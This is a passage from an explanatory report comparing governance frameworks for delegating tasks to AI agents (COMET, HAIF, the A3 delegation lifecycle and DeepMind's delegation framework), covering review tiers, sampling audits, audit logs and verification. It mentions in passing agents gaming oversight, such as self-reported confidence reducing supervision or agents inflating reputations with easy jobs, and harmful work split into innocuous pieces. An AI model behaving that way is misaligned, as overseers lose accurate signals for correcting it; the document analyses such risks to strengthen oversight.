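In the editorial pipeline, each agent scores its confidence in its own output, so an overconfident agent would receive less supervision. Arango describes a better method for models that run on the company's own computers. These models must pass tests on tasks held back from training before they can work at a given COMET level.

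Monitoring may then push the score in the wrong direction. Clerks who stop reading cases carefully will override the agent less often, and the shop could take this as a sign that the agent has improved. If the agent's confidence score then rose to 0.9, the rule would remove the review. To prevent this, the shop could regularly have a second clerk judge a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's decisions.

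### The sample RACI chart

According to the home page, COMET ends with a RACI chart. An organisation uploads its procedures and organisation charts, and an AI system extracts the roles and tasks and assigns each task one of the five levels. Staff then answer questions on their own devices in a workshop, while a dashboard shows the facilitator where they disagree. This workshop may be the most valuable part of COMET, since the discussion seems to have been more useful than the finished table in the Michigan prisons department.

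The home page shows a sample chart for aircraft maintenance. Here it is with a column for each letter instead of each role:

| Task | R (does the work) | A (answers for it) | C (consulted) | I (informed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDI inspection | Inspector | Supervisor | AI agent | Mechanic |
| Parts requisition | AI agent | Nobody | Mechanic | Supervisor and inspector |
| Engine trending | AI agent | Supervisor | Inspector | Mechanic |

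NDI, or non-destructive inspection, means looking for cracks and other faults without damaging the part. The inspector does the work, the supervisor is accountable for it, and the inspector can consult the AI agent, perhaps about where similar parts have cracked before. The mechanic is told the result. This row follows the rules of RACI and fits the task's level of 2 ("human").

In the second row, the AI agent orders the parts after consulting the mechanic, and the supervisor and inspector are informed. Nobody has an A, so if the agent orders the wrong bolts and an aircraft stays on the ground for two days, the chart doesn't show who is accountable. Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025), which also includes a template with a column for an AI agent, requires exactly one A for each task.

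Parts requisition is the only level 5 task in the chart, so the missing A could be a mistake or could reflect a belief that a fully autonomous task needs no accountable person. Either way, the omission conflicts with Arkona Research's promise of a chart that names the agent "alongside the humans accountable for the work". The mechanic's C is also puzzling, because an agent that has to consult a mechanic before it orders anything is not fully autonomous.

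Changing the supervisor's I to an A would fix the row in the chart. To meet Kacianka and Pretschner's two conditions, the supervisor would also need to see the orders and be able to correct the agent, for example through a spending limit or a right to cancel.

In the third row, engine trending, the supervisor is again accountable (A). Engine trending means following an engine's readings over time to spot wear. The agent does this in consultation with the inspector, and the mechanic is told the result. The supervisor's job is harder than in the first row, because the supervisor can ask an inspector to explain a missed crack but may get a less reliable explanation from software that missed a rising oil temperature.

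According to the home page, every cell of a COMET chart cites the standard behind it, but the sample shows no citations. A standard might support keeping a person accountable for an inspection, but it is unlikely to settle whether this company's mechanic should be consulted or informed.

### The catalogue of 816 tasks

Arkona first assigned its agents whole areas of work, such as "data ingestion", but found that a single area could include both watching network connections and querying a system for new files. Arkona Research therefore listed 816 separate tasks with their inputs, outputs, dependencies and estimated complexity, and gave each a level on the seven-level scale. Arango later reported 842 tasks on five levels. The list may simply have grown, but there is no published explanation for the change from seven levels to five.

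Each task has a record that software can read. In the published example, the task is a daily system health report with the level "Review". When an agent takes on such a task, COMET reads the level and sends the work to a queue for a person to check. Because the level controls what happens to the work, it is a clear improvement on a policy document that agents never receive. If the shop gave "decide refunds above €100" the level "Review", a clerk would receive the case even if the agent had high confidence in its decision.

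Arkona adds "agent contracts", which list what each agent can and cannot do, so the software can check whether an agent qualifies for a task at a given level. Arkona Research's *Inter-Agent Task Delegation* describes a similar check when one agent passes work to another. If the task requires more authority than the second agent has, the software blocks the transfer and the first agent has to escalate the task.

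However, the sample record would make a poor delegation record. It identifies the task, the agent and the level, but has no field for the reviewer, the accountable person, the risk score or the date of the next review. The queue might hold 60 refunds on a Monday morning while each clerk assumes that another is handling them. The shop could fix this cheaply by adding a few fields:

| Field | Entry for large refunds |
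|---|---|
| Reviewer | The support clerk on duty |
| Accountable person | The support manager |
| If nobody reviews the case within a day | Alert the manager; do not pay |
| Risk and confidence | 4 and 0.85, from a test on 500 claims |
| Next review of the level | March 1, or when the model changes |

The last field matters because Arkona also uses the level to choose the AI model. To save money, it runs tasks at the two most autonomous levels on its own computers where it can, and sends complex reasoning to Anthropic's Claude. The least supervised tasks may therefore go to cheaper, less capable models. This can work for simple, well-defined tasks, but the confidence score has to come from the model that will do the work.

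### What a SHA-256 hash can prove

The last step is an audit trail in which, according to Arkona Research, the system signs every action "with SHA-256". SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one.

Suppose the log records a €60 refund for the kettle, and the shop keeps a copy of the entry's hash somewhere safe. If someone later changes the amount to €600, the entry will no longer match the hash. But SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone can calculate a hash. If the hashes are stored with the log, whoever changes the amount can replace the hash too.

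For the same reason, a hash alone doesn't show who acted. If an intruder writes "the refund agent paid €60", the hash is the same as if the refund agent had written it. Arkona's message system uses matching hashes to recognise when an agent has sent the same request twice. According to OriginStamp, a vendor of such tools, a hash proves what someone logged, while a digital signature proves who logged it. A signature requires a private key, and the shop needs a reliable way to link that key to a particular agent.

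Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains one way to do this for the files that describe an agent. An automated build system proves its identity and receives a certificate that links it to a signing key for a few minutes. The system signs the file, and the signature and certificate go into a public log that people can add to but not delete from. In a draft specification for evidence of agents' actions, Emirdag points out that whoever runs an agent can usually alter its audit log. An outside log also helps with this problem.

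Arkona Research's *Multi-agent communication patterns* goes too far in stating that signing messages with SHA-256 ensures their authenticity. Arkona may also use real signatures, since many signature methods include SHA-256. It repeatedly mentions "signed" records in its articles but doesn't name a signature method or explain who holds the keys.

Even a perfect signature would prove only that the refund agent sent €60, not that the kettle was cracked.

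### Which parts rest on NIST or IEEE documents

COMET's risk step has the clearest basis in a standard or guideline, because likelihood and impact both come from SP 800-30, though the article on the risk engine gets that document's title wrong. Arkona Research's *From NIST Frameworks to Running Code* adds a rule on which agents may use a software analysis tool and connects it to control AC-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. This rule limits what an agent can access once it has a task, but doesn't help decide whether the agent should have the task.

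The claims about IEEE are harder to trace. The seven-step article names no IEEE standard, and the article on running code mentions IEEE standards only as something the company is considering. Other articles name three different documents:

| Part of COMET | IEEE document | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Logging the time, confidence and reasons when one agent hands work to another | IEEE 7001-2021 | Fairly well, since the standard covers transparency |
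| Giving people time to stop an article before it goes out | IEEE 7000-2021 | Poorly, since the standard covers designing a system around people's values |
| Separating decisions that agents can make from those that need a person | IEEE 7010 | Poorly, since the document covers effects on human well-being |

The first claim, from Arkona Research's *Agent Battle Rhythm*, comes closest to using "informed by" properly. It gives the standard's number, its year, and a specific practice. It omits only the provision that led to the practice.

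The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which decide most cases, do not come from any of these documents. Arkona Research is also exploring whether reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, could train the decision matrix. A shop that allowed this would need to record each threshold change and who approved it, because lowering a threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 could remove the clerk from thousands of refunds overnight.

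## HAIF and the AI Delegation Lifecycle: models for project teams

COMET's decision rule relies on a confidence score that a manager can raise by choosing a different formula. The Human-AI Integration Framework (HAIF), which Marc Bara proposed in February 2026, relies on the AI system's track record instead. The system gains independence on a type of task after weeks of acceptable results for the team that uses it, and loses that independence as soon as it makes a serious mistake.

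HAIF is for teams that already use agile methods such as Scrum. A Scrum team keeps a list of its work, called the backlog, and works through it in fixed periods called sprints, which might last two weeks. Each sprint starts with a planning meeting and ends with a retrospective, in which the team discusses how the work went. Teams make HAIF's decisions in these meetings, so a small team needs no new roles. Stefan Wolpers, a Scrum trainer, took a similar approach in the AI Delegation Lifecycle a few months later.

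### HAIF's four principles

Bara starts from a paradox. As AI improves, a team finds it harder to justify checking the results, but the consequences of not checking get worse.

The first principle is that every AI output has a named human owner before it leaves the team or informs a decision. This holds at every level of autonomy, so the parts order in COMET's sample chart could not go ahead until someone was listed as accountable. The owner of a very independent agent doesn't have to read everything it produces but must confirm that the monitoring worked. Bara thinks nobody has enough reason to keep the checks strict if a process is accountable instead of a person. The owner also needs the time, skill and authority to reject the output, requirements that are close to the two conditions Kacianka and Pretschner set for accountability.

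Delegation also has to be explicit and reversible. The team keeps a registry of what it has delegated, and can give any task back to a person without embarrassing anyone. Bara worries that teams under pressure will keep raising the AI's autonomy and never lower it. Reversing a delegation doesn't undo its effects. If the shop takes refunds away from its agent on Tuesday, it still doesn't get back the €60 that the agent paid on Monday.

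The third principle is to plan time for checking and to record what the checks find. For work that a person reviews in full, Bara budgets 15–30% of the effort for specifying the task and 30–60% for checking the result. If both figures refer to the effort without AI, a clerk who used to spend ten hours a week on refunds would still spend 4.5 to 9 hours. A shop that had expected to save all ten hours would probably start skipping reviews.

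Finally, people have to stay competent, so they regularly do delegated tasks without AI. Otherwise they will lose the ability to judge its work, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The shop could apply this by having clerks settle every claim themselves one day a month.

### Four ratings and a decision matrix

The team rates each task on four inputs:

- **structuredness:** how well defined the task's inputs, limits and expected result are;
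- **verifiability:** how easily someone can check the result;
- **consequence of error:** how much harm a mistake would do;
- **demonstrated capability:** how well the AI has done this particular type of task so far.

The first three can be low, medium or high. Demonstrated capability starts at "unproven" and can rise to "emerging", "established" and "mature". Even a highly capable new model starts at "unproven" on a task it has never done for the team.

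A matrix turns the ratings into one of four tiers or a ban on AI, which Bara calls "AI-restricted". For refunds, they would mean the following:

| Outcome | What happens to a refund |
|---|---|
| AI-restricted | The clerk handles the complaint without any AI |
| Tier 1, assisted | The clerk does the work, and the agent helps with the search or the wording |
| Tier 2, supervised | The agent prepares the refund, and the clerk reviews it before the money leaves |
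| Tier 3, monitored | The agent pays, and the clerk checks a sample afterwards |
| Tier 4, bounded | The agent pays within set limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out occasional audits |

Tier 1 is the default, and Bara expects most of a team's work to stay there. Here is what the matrix gives for some of the shop's tasks, with invented ratings:

| Task | Structure | Verifiability | Capability | Consequence | Outcome |
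|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort complaints by product | High | High | Mature | Low | Tier 4 |
| Tell customers where their parcel is | High | High | Mature | Medium | Tier 3 |
| Decide refunds up to €100 | Medium | Medium | Established | Medium | Tier 2 |
| The same, with a new agent | Medium | Medium | Unproven | Medium | Tier 1, as a pilot |
| Judge whether a customer is lying | Medium | Low | Established | Medium | Tier 1 |
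| Decide refunds above €100 | Medium | Medium | Emerging | High | AI-restricted |
| Answer a customer whom a kettle has burned | Low | Low | Unproven | High | AI-restricted |

This avoids two faults in COMET's published rule. HAIF takes verifiability into account, and it does not assign a task to a poor agent merely because the risk is low. The matrix is also cautious, because only one combination of ratings, that of the sorting task, leads to Tier 4.

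The ratings are still open to interpretation. Bara counts financial harm as a high consequence and an external error of moderate cost as a medium one, and a wrong €60 refund fits both descriptions. If the shop rates it "high", the third task drops from Tier 2 to Tier 1, and the clerk again makes every decision.

The matrix also covers only 29 of the 36 possible combinations of structuredness, verifiability and capability. One missing combination is a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI's record is only "emerging", which must be among the most common situations in a team that has just started using AI.

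A more serious problem affects tasks with a high consequence of error. The matrix bans an unproven AI from such tasks, but the AI can improve its capability rating only through evidence from lower tiers. A banned agent produces no evidence, so the ban, taken literally, is permanent. The shop could get around this by having the agent judge 500 old claims whose outcomes the shop already knows, or by treating large and small refunds as one type of task and building the record on small ones. The test on old claims seems safer, since large claims may attract a different kind of fraud than small ones.

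### Slow promotion and fast demotion

An AI system moves up one tier at a time. Bara recommends at least three cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3 before each move up. On that schedule, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 16 cycles, or 32 weeks with two-week sprints. During each period, the error rate has to stay below a threshold, with no critical errors, and the team has to confirm that it can carry out the checks the next tier requires.

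HAIF gives no figures for the error thresholds, and the number of cycles is a poor measure of how much evidence a team has. A team that has AI write three pieces of code per two-week sprint will see 15 in five cycles. Even if all 15 are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. A shop with 200 refunds a week would see 2,000 in the same ten weeks and know its error rate quite precisely. It would make sense to require a minimum number of both cycles and checked outputs.

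The supplier may also replace the model during those 32 weeks. Bara wants a team to reassess the tier if a model's behaviour drifts, but the suggested registry has no column for the model's version, so the shop should add one.

The team demotes a task immediately after a critical error, or when it no longer has enough time for the checks. It also demotes a task if the error rate exceeds the threshold for two cycles in a row, which could mean four weeks of bad refunds, but any member can do so sooner without asking for approval. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because demoting a good agent by mistake only takes up some of the clerks' time, whereas keeping a bad one at Tier 4 loses the shop money and customers.

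At Tier 3 the team finds errors by sampling, and Bara suggests that teams without past data start by checking 20% of outputs. Any single faulty output then has an 80% chance of going unchecked. If the agent pays 400 refunds in a cycle and four are wrong, the clerk checks 80 refunds and has a 41% chance of checking none of the four. If 40 were wrong, the sample would contain about eight of them, and the clerk would almost certainly notice a problem.

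Sampling therefore works well for discovering that an agent has become unreliable, but poorly for stopping any particular mistake. Even if the clerk checks a wrong refund, they may miss the error, and the shop has already paid the money. Tier 3 suits tasks in which an occasional mistake does little harm or is easy to undo. For other tasks, the shop needs either automatic checks on every payment, which HAIF includes at this tier, or a clerk's review before payment.

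### A six-person team tries it

Bara illustrates HAIF with an invented team of six that makes software for businesses. The team has used AI for four months without a formal framework and is now classifying the work for a two-week sprint. The last column below shows the matrix's result for each task. The scenario states structuredness only for the security review, so the column uses assumed values, which are favourable for the code, tests and release notes, and medium for any missing ratings of the documentation and migration script.

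| Work | Ratings in the scenario | Scenario's choice | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three API endpoints (points where other programs connect) | Capability established, verifiability high, consequence medium | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Five unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) | Capability mature, verifiability high, consequence low | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| User documentation | Capability emerging, verifiability medium, consequence medium | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
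| Security review | Structuredness low, consequence high | AI-restricted | AI-restricted |
| Release notes | Capability established, verifiability high, consequence medium | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Migration script (moves live customer data) | Capability emerging, consequence high | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |

Three of the six choices depart from the matrix. The choice for unit tests is more cautious than the matrix, which may be due to the promotion rule. Four months is about eight sprints, just enough for Tier 3 and half of what Tier 4 requires. However, the team kept no registry in those months, so it lacks the documented evidence that Bara wants before anything starts at Tier 3.

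The other two departures give the AI more freedom than the matrix does. The documentation turns out to need a lot of revision, so the team moves it to Tier 1, where the matrix would have put it from the start. The matrix would have ruled out AI for the migration script. Either task could fall into one of the matrix's gaps if its structuredness or verifiability were higher, but the scenario doesn't mention those properties.

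Bara describes the results of the matrix as defaults, so a team may override them. But Bara, who designed the matrix, overrides it without explanation on half the tasks in an example, and a busy team will probably do the same. The shop should record all four ratings for each task and give a reason whenever it chooses a higher tier than the matrix result, so that people can later tell a deliberate exception from a mistake.

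The rest of the sprint is more convincing. On day 3, a reviewer finds that an API endpoint breaks a business rule, although the code looks professional and passes its tests. On day 7, the team learns that a unit test contains a faulty check. It had sampled only two other tests, and both were fine. On day 9, a developer admits adding an AI-written configuration file without a review. The file is correct, but the team records the breach and discusses it without blame.

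At the retrospective, the team raises the sampling rate for unit tests from 15% to 25%. The original rate was below the 20% that Bara recommends for a team without past data. One developer says they have not written a unit test from scratch for three months, so the team schedules a period of testing without AI.

The team estimates each endpoint at five story points, a relative measure of effort, compared with eight without AI. This saves only 38% of the effort, including review, and one endpoint in three still failed its first review.

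In the illustration, Bara puts the overhead at about 30 minutes of planning and 15 minutes of retrospective per sprint. If all six people attend, that comes to four and a half person-hours, on top of the reviews. Bara leaves field tests to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since.

### Hard questions for HAIF

Bara considers the objection that the AI may be better at the task than its reviewer, and replies that checking work is usually easier than doing it. A developer who could not invent an efficient sorting algorithm can still confirm that one sorts correctly. If nobody on the team can check the result, the team should not delegate the task at that tier. Bara concedes that sometimes no available person can verify the AI's work, and recommends automated testing and formal verification for those cases because human review would be a formality.

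This works better for a sorting algorithm than for a claim about a cracked kettle. A clerk has to look at the photo and judge the crack again to check the agent's judgment, and no program can prove who dropped the parcel. The tests also passed on day 3 despite the broken business rule, so the reviewer had to know what the company wanted. Tools can do part of the checking, but someone still has to tell them what counts as correct.

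To check the reviewers themselves, Bara suggests having people do some work without AI to measure their own skill, bringing in outside auditors, and planting errors to see how many the reviewers find. Bara expects these checks to be among the first things a busy team drops.

Bara admits that some teams will skip the whole process under pressure, but hopes that others will keep it because they soon see better estimates, fewer defects after delivery and less arguing about blame. No data yet support these benefits. Bara's advice to start small seems more likely to help. A team can begin by putting a person's name on every AI output, having that person check it against a list, and asking at the retrospective whether AI helped or created extra work. The checklist matters because it isn't enough to read an output and decide that it looks good. For a document, the reviewer traces each claim to its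 source and looks for what is missing.

The hardest objection to HAIF is that some work has no hand-over. HAIF assumes that a person specifies a task, the AI produces something, and a person checks it. But a consultant might develop a strategy over 40 exchanges with an AI assistant and be unable to separate their own ideas from the AI's by the end. HAIF would put this work in Tier 1, where checking is part of the person's normal work, but this gives the consultant very little guidance on what to check.

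Bara offers three temporary measures for long sessions:

- every 25 to 30 minutes, explain the decisions so far in your own words and without AI;
- note each change of direction that the AI suggested, and review these at the end;
- before finishing, find the three strongest arguments against the conclusion without the AI's help.

The last is probably the most useful. Someone who has absorbed the AI's reasoning can easily rephrase it and feel that it is their own, but they will find it harder to argue against the conclusion if that reasoning is all they have. Still, Bara calls the gap a structural limitation, and it affects a growing share of AI use. HAIF also leaves out agents that delegate to other agents, because Bara wants accountability to trace back to one person.

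### Assist, Automate, Avoid

Wolpers's system begins with a much simpler decision than HAIF's matrix. Wolpers (2026), in *The A3 Framework*, asks people to put a task into one of three categories before they write a prompt:

- **Assist:** the AI drafts or analyses, and a person reviews the result and decides.
- **Automate:** the AI carries out the task under explicit rules, and a person audits the results at set intervals.
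- **Avoid:** the task stays with people, because a failure would damage trust or a relationship.

Drafting a reply about the kettle would be Assist, and paying small refunds without a clerk would be Automate. Avoid means using no AI at all, and Wolpers's examples include giving feedback on someone's performance and mediating a conflict. If a manager asks AI for "just a starting point" for a delicate email, the draft will still influence the manager's thinking, and parts of it will end up in the final version.

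The rule takes seconds to apply, and people who disagree about a task can see what they disagree about. But it has no ratings, so two managers could put the same refund into different categories and have no way to settle it. Under HAIF, they would have to say whether they disagree about how hard the result is to check or how serious a mistake would be.

The border between Assist and Automate is also unclear. In January, Wolpers described release notes as a candidate for Automate even though a person reviewed them before they went out. *The AI Definition of Done*, a later article on his Age-of-Product blog, labels output "AI-automated" only if nobody reviews it before release, so the same release notes would now be "AI-assisted". The later definition is better because it depends on whether someone reads the text. A draft that a manager sends without reading is automated, whatever the team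 calls it.

### The six stages, applied to a Friday update

Age-of-Product's *The AI Delegation Lifecycle* describes what happens to a task in the first two categories. It covers recurring work, such as drafting a report every Friday, in which AI output ends up in a team's documents, routine operations or messages to outsiders. It doesn't cover one-off requests, such as asking a model for five ideas.

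Wolpers's main teaching example is a report of that kind. Berlin Product People's *If You Can Facilitate a Retrospective, You Can Audit Your AI* describes a team that has a model draft its Friday status update from the project board. The workflow's owner reviews each draft, and for three months all goes well. Then an update tells a large prospective customer that a security feature is in use. The team had dropped the feature, but its old title was still on the board, and the model's behaviour had changed too. The six stages would apply to this update as follows:

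| Stage | What the team decides | The Friday update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | Whether AI should do the work, and how independently | Assist: the model drafts and a manager decides |
| 2. Route and boundaries | Which model and data to use, and what is good enough | A mid-priced model on a business plan, with no customer names |
| 3. Hand over | Who does which part, who owns the result and when to stop | The manager owns the update and can write it by hand if the draft fails |
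| 4. Define done | What the text must satisfy before it leaves the team | The manager has checked every claim about a feature against the release notes |
| 5. Inspect | Whether the arrangement still works | Each month, the team traces three recent updates to their sources |
| 6. Roll up | What to show a customer or manager who asks | The records from the other stages |

At the first stage, teams tend to make the mistake of moving gradually from Assist to Automate without ever deciding to. They check every update at first, then most of them, and eventually none.

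The second stage concerns cost and privacy as well as quality. In Age-of-Product's *How the A3 Delegation System Helps to Avoid AI Debt*, a summer 2026 talk, Wolpers divides models into three groups: local models that run on the company's own computers, mid-priced hosted models, and the most capable and expensive models. Drafting an update from tidy release data doesn't require the most expensive models. A local model may suit work with data that must stay inside the company. HAIF's matrix has no equivalent of this stage.

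For the third stage, *The A3 Handoff Canvas* (Wolpers, 2026) provides a form with six fields: the split of the work, the inputs, the outputs, the validation, the response to failure, and the records. "I review it" is too vague for the split because it leaves out what the person compares with what. Wolpers fills in the form for a sprint summary. A person checks three items or 20% of them, whichever is more, up to eight. If two or more checks fail, the team discards the draft and does the job by hand.

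For a summary with 30 items, that means six checks. A single false item would be missed 80% of the time, as would a single faulty output at HAIF's Tier 3. Wolpers at least does the sampling before the text goes out. This much sampling would still be too little for the Friday update, where one false claim about a security feature was enough to cause the damage.

The fourth stage deals with this. Scrum teams already have a "definition of done", a standard that a piece of the product must meet. Wolpers wants a one-page version for each class of AI-assisted work. The page for updates that leave the company requires the manager to check every claim about a feature's status, every time, which Wolpers estimates at four minutes a week. A footer names the reviewer. (The published page then forbids "Assist" for this work, presumably a slip for "Automate".)

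The page also has a stop rule. If the team has to correct facts in two updates it sent in the same review cycle, it goes back to writing updates by hand until it has revised the standard. The first cycle lasts four updates, so the rule allows one false update in four. That seems far too lenient for a text that could lose the team a major customer. Under HAIF, a false claim that the team regarded as a critical error would demote the task at once, and Wolpers's page could easily include the same rule.

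Wolpers recommends that a team write these pages in a 75-minute workshop. Pairs draft them separately and then argue about the differences, because people rarely follow a standard they simply downloaded.

The fifth stage is an audit of 45 to 60 minutes, monthly or every other sprint. The team checks four things for each workflow:

- whether recent outputs still meet the standard, and whether their sources are still reliable;
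- whether the model is still good enough, or better and more expensive than necessary;
- whether someone who still works there could stop the workflow today;
- whether people have stopped reviewing what they are supposed to review.

The team can look at review times to see whether people read drafts before approving them. Someone who approves a draft in four seconds has not read it. To expose the false claim, the team would need to check it against an independent source, such as the release notes. The project board was wrong, so tracing the claim back to it would only lead to a ticket that confirmed the claim.

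The sixth stage needs no new document. If a customer asks how the team controls its use of AI, the team should be able to answer with its existing decisions, standards and audit logs. Wolpers warns against a separate presentation full of confident claims, which the team may be unable to defend at the first sharp question. Existing records only serve this purpose if people filled them in while doing the work. Wolpers uses the term "governance theater" for completing a form afterwards to justify what already happened.

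The stages need not follow a strict order. A bad audit can send a task back to the first stage, and a team can start with whichever stage causes it the most trouble. An inventory of tasks comes before all six stages, and a general agreement about the team's use of AI applies throughout.

Wolpers sells courses and workshops on the system and has published no test of it. The software company Atlassian ran the nearest experiment, adding AI to the retrospectives of 33 of its own teams. Retrospectives are similar to Wolpers's audit, but the experiment tested neither the six stages nor HAIF's tiers.

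### What each model asks a team to write down

HAIF and the lifecycle agree on the basics, since both require a named owner, a standard for checking and a regular review. Their records differ in what they let the team reconstruct later:

| Record | HAIF | AI Delegation Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Which work needs an entry | Every item in the backlog | Recurring work delegated to AI |
| Reason for the AI's role | Four ratings and a tier | One of three categories |
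| Accountable person | A named owner for each item | A named owner for each workflow |
| What to check | A checklist for each type of task | One page per class of work, with the source to check against |
| Model and permitted data | No fixed entry | Both, with a reason for the choice of model |
| Past performance | Error rates, types of error and review times | Results of each audit |
| When to reduce the AI's role | General rules for demotion | A stop rule for each class of work |
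| Work without AI | Regular periods to keep up skills | A manual fallback if the AI fails |

HAIF provides better evidence of whether an agent has earned its autonomy. If the support manager wants to know why the agent pays small refunds unsupervised, the registry should contain months of error rates. The lifecycle's record might show only that the team chose Automate in June and that three outputs looked fine in July.

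The lifecycle covers the details of a working arrangement better than HAIF. Its forms specify which data a new clerk should remove, which source to check and what to do if the agent fails ten minutes before a deadline, whereas HAIF would give the clerk a tier, an owner and a general checklist. However, the lifecycle's manual fallback does less for people's skills than HAIF's periods without AI, because a clerk may not have practised the task for months when the fallback is needed.

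A shop could combine them with fairly little effort by using HAIF's four ratings to make Wolpers's first decision, keeping his one-page standard for each class of refund, and recording the number of errors at every audit. For the kettle, the entry might read: refunds up to €100, Tier 2, owned by the support manager, 6 errors in 400 checked claims, model version 3.2, next review on March 1. A clerk could update that line in a minute, and the manager could cite it to refuse a proposal to drop the review.

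## Google DeepMind's framework for delegation in chains of agents

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from February 2026, is mainly about agents that delegate to other agents, which HAIF leaves out. Tomašev and colleagues expect millions of specialised agents to work inside companies and public services, and propose rules for how these agents hand work to one another. Their definition of delegation requires a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as clear roles and limits, a clear intention, and some way for the parties to establish trust.

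Suppose the shop's owner is thinking of selling coffee grinders and asks a research agent for a market report. The research agent has a price agent collect rivals' prices, and pays a person to count the grinders on the shelves of a store across town. The framework covers all three hand-overs.

### Eleven properties of a task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties that affect how to delegate a task:

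| Property | Question | The market report |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How hard is it, and how many steps does it have? | Dozens of steps, a few of them hard |
| Criticality | How bad is a failure? | The shop could be left with a room full of unsold grinders |
| Uncertainty | How unclear are the inputs and the chance of success? | Rivals' sales figures may be unobtainable |
| Duration | How long will it take? | Two days |
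| Cost | What will it use up in money and computing? | About €50 |
| Resource requirements | Which tools, data and skills does it need? | Web access and a paid database |
| Constraints | Which legal, ethical or practical limits apply? | Some websites forbid automated copying |
| Verifiability | How easily can someone check the result? | Easily for prices, hardly at all for the advice |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effects? | Yes for a draft, perhaps not for an order of stock |
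| Contextuality | How much background does it need, and how sensitive is it? | It needs the shop's profit margins |
| Subjectivity | Is success a matter of preference? | Partly, since owners differ in their appetite for risk |

The framework has no formula for combining the eleven task characteristics, but verifiability and reversibility matter most for how much freedom to grant an agent. If the delegator can easily check the result, even an unknown agent can do the job, because the delegator will notice bad work. If checking is difficult, the delegator needs an agent it already trusts or close supervision. If a sub-task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent when the effects are reversible, but has to stop or call a person when the task is critical and irreversible.

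Criticality alone is a worse guide to how much supervision a task needs. A new payment page is critical to an online shop, but an agent can build it with little supervision if the shop tests it on a copy of the site and can restore the old page in a minute.

### From a task to a verified result

The framework has nine components, in roughly the order in which a delegator would need them:

| Component | Input | Output |
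|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The goal and its properties | Sub-tasks with a way to check each, some of them marked for people |
| Assignment | Sub-tasks and bids from agents or people | A contract that sets the role, limits, reports and penalties |
| Optimisation | Each option's cost, speed, quality, privacy and risk | A choice that no other option beats on every count |
| Coordination | Signs of trouble, such as a missed deadline | A new plan, a replacement or a call to a person |
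| Monitoring | Progress reports, logs and visible effects | Evidence of progress, or an alert |
| Trust and reputation | The record of past work | A decision on how much freedom to allow |
| Permissions | What the sub-task needs, and the level of trust | Narrow, temporary access |
| Verified completion | The finished work and evidence about it | A signed receipt and payment, or a dispute |
| Security | Known threats and suspicious behaviour | Safeguards, and revoked access after an attack |

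Several of these run throughout the task. If the price agent stops answering, monitoring detects this and coordination brings in a backup, perhaps one already named in the contract. Tomašev and colleagues add waiting periods before an agent can bid again, because otherwise two mediocre agents might pass a job back and forth.

The framework distinguishes reputation (an agent's public record) from trust (each delegator's private judgement for a particular task). An agent can inflate a simple record by accepting only easy jobs, so the framework favours signed credentials for specific skills. Permissions also include the right to grant permissions to other agents. The price agent may be excellent at reading websites but a poor judge of which other agents should see the shop's profit margins.

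There are four ways to verify a result: the delegator can inspect it, an outside auditor can inspect it, the agent that did the work can supply a cryptographic proof, or several agents can judge it and decide by majority vote. A cryptographic proof can show that the right program ran on certain data without revealing the data, but not that the data, such as a price list, was up to date. A majority vote is unreliable if every agent makes the same mistake. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that copies of one model with different role names do not provide independent evidence.

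The framework asks every delegator to break work into small pieces, which worsens a security problem. A dishonest delegator can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, and an agent that sees only one piece has little reason to refuse it.

### Splitting a market report until each part can be checked

Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator may hand over a sub-task only if someone can verify its result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits the sub-task again until each piece can be checked with an available method.

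Nobody can test "write a good market report on coffee grinders", so the research agent splits it:

| Part | Possible check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of 30 rival grinders | A program reopens each page and compares the price | Delegate |
| Main complaints in 500 customer reviews | A second agent sorts 50 of them independently | Delegate |
| Profit per grinder | Recalculate: €90 − €60 = €30 | Delegate |
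| Sales needed to recover €12,000 in starting costs | Recalculate: 12,000 ÷ 30 = 400 | Delegate |
| Sales in the first year | None until the year is over | Split again |

The forecast of 600 grinder sales a year assumes that the shop's website gets 20,000 visitors and that 3% of them buy a grinder. The shop can check the visitor count against its website's records, but the 3% is a guess based on kettles. The shop makes a profit of €6,000 at 3%, but only breaks even at 2%, which is 400 sales.

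Splitting the task has been useful because it showed the owner that the advice depends on one doubtful number. But further splitting may not produce a way to test that number. Under a strict reading of the rule, the agent could not delegate the forecast at all, even though the owner wanted the report for that forecast.

The report can be misleading even if every part passes its check. All 30 prices may be correct but come from expensive shops, or the agent may have missed that the largest rival is about to halve its price. Checking the parts won't reveal one that nobody thought to include, so someone who knows the business has to read the whole report.

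Tomašev and colleagues allow for some of this, since they expect people to handle certain sub-tasks and to settle disputes about subjective ones. In a later Google Cloud blog post, *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) accept that it may be impossible to make a plan in which everything can be graded reliably, and suggest that people focus on the parts that can't be. This is a better rule than the one in the original framework. Similarly, in *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, programs verify exact results, several agents repeat tasks whose results vary but can be measured, and people review the rest, such as legal drafts.

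*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a way to supervise work without checking each piece. Its author had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language that the author did not need to read. The systems gave a reason for every choice and sent screenshots, and the author tested whether each promised function worked. For the grinders, the owner would ask why the agent chose 3%, learn that the figure came from kettles, and object that far more people need a kettle than a grinder. The method is limited because the author could confirm reasons about the app's purpose but could only read and question the technical ones, and because screenshots don't reveal security holes.

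*DelegateEval* (2026) applies the principle to whole agent platforms. It assesses whether, as tasks and circumstances change, agents still produce results that others can verify and still keep their commitments.

### What human organisations predict about sub-delegation

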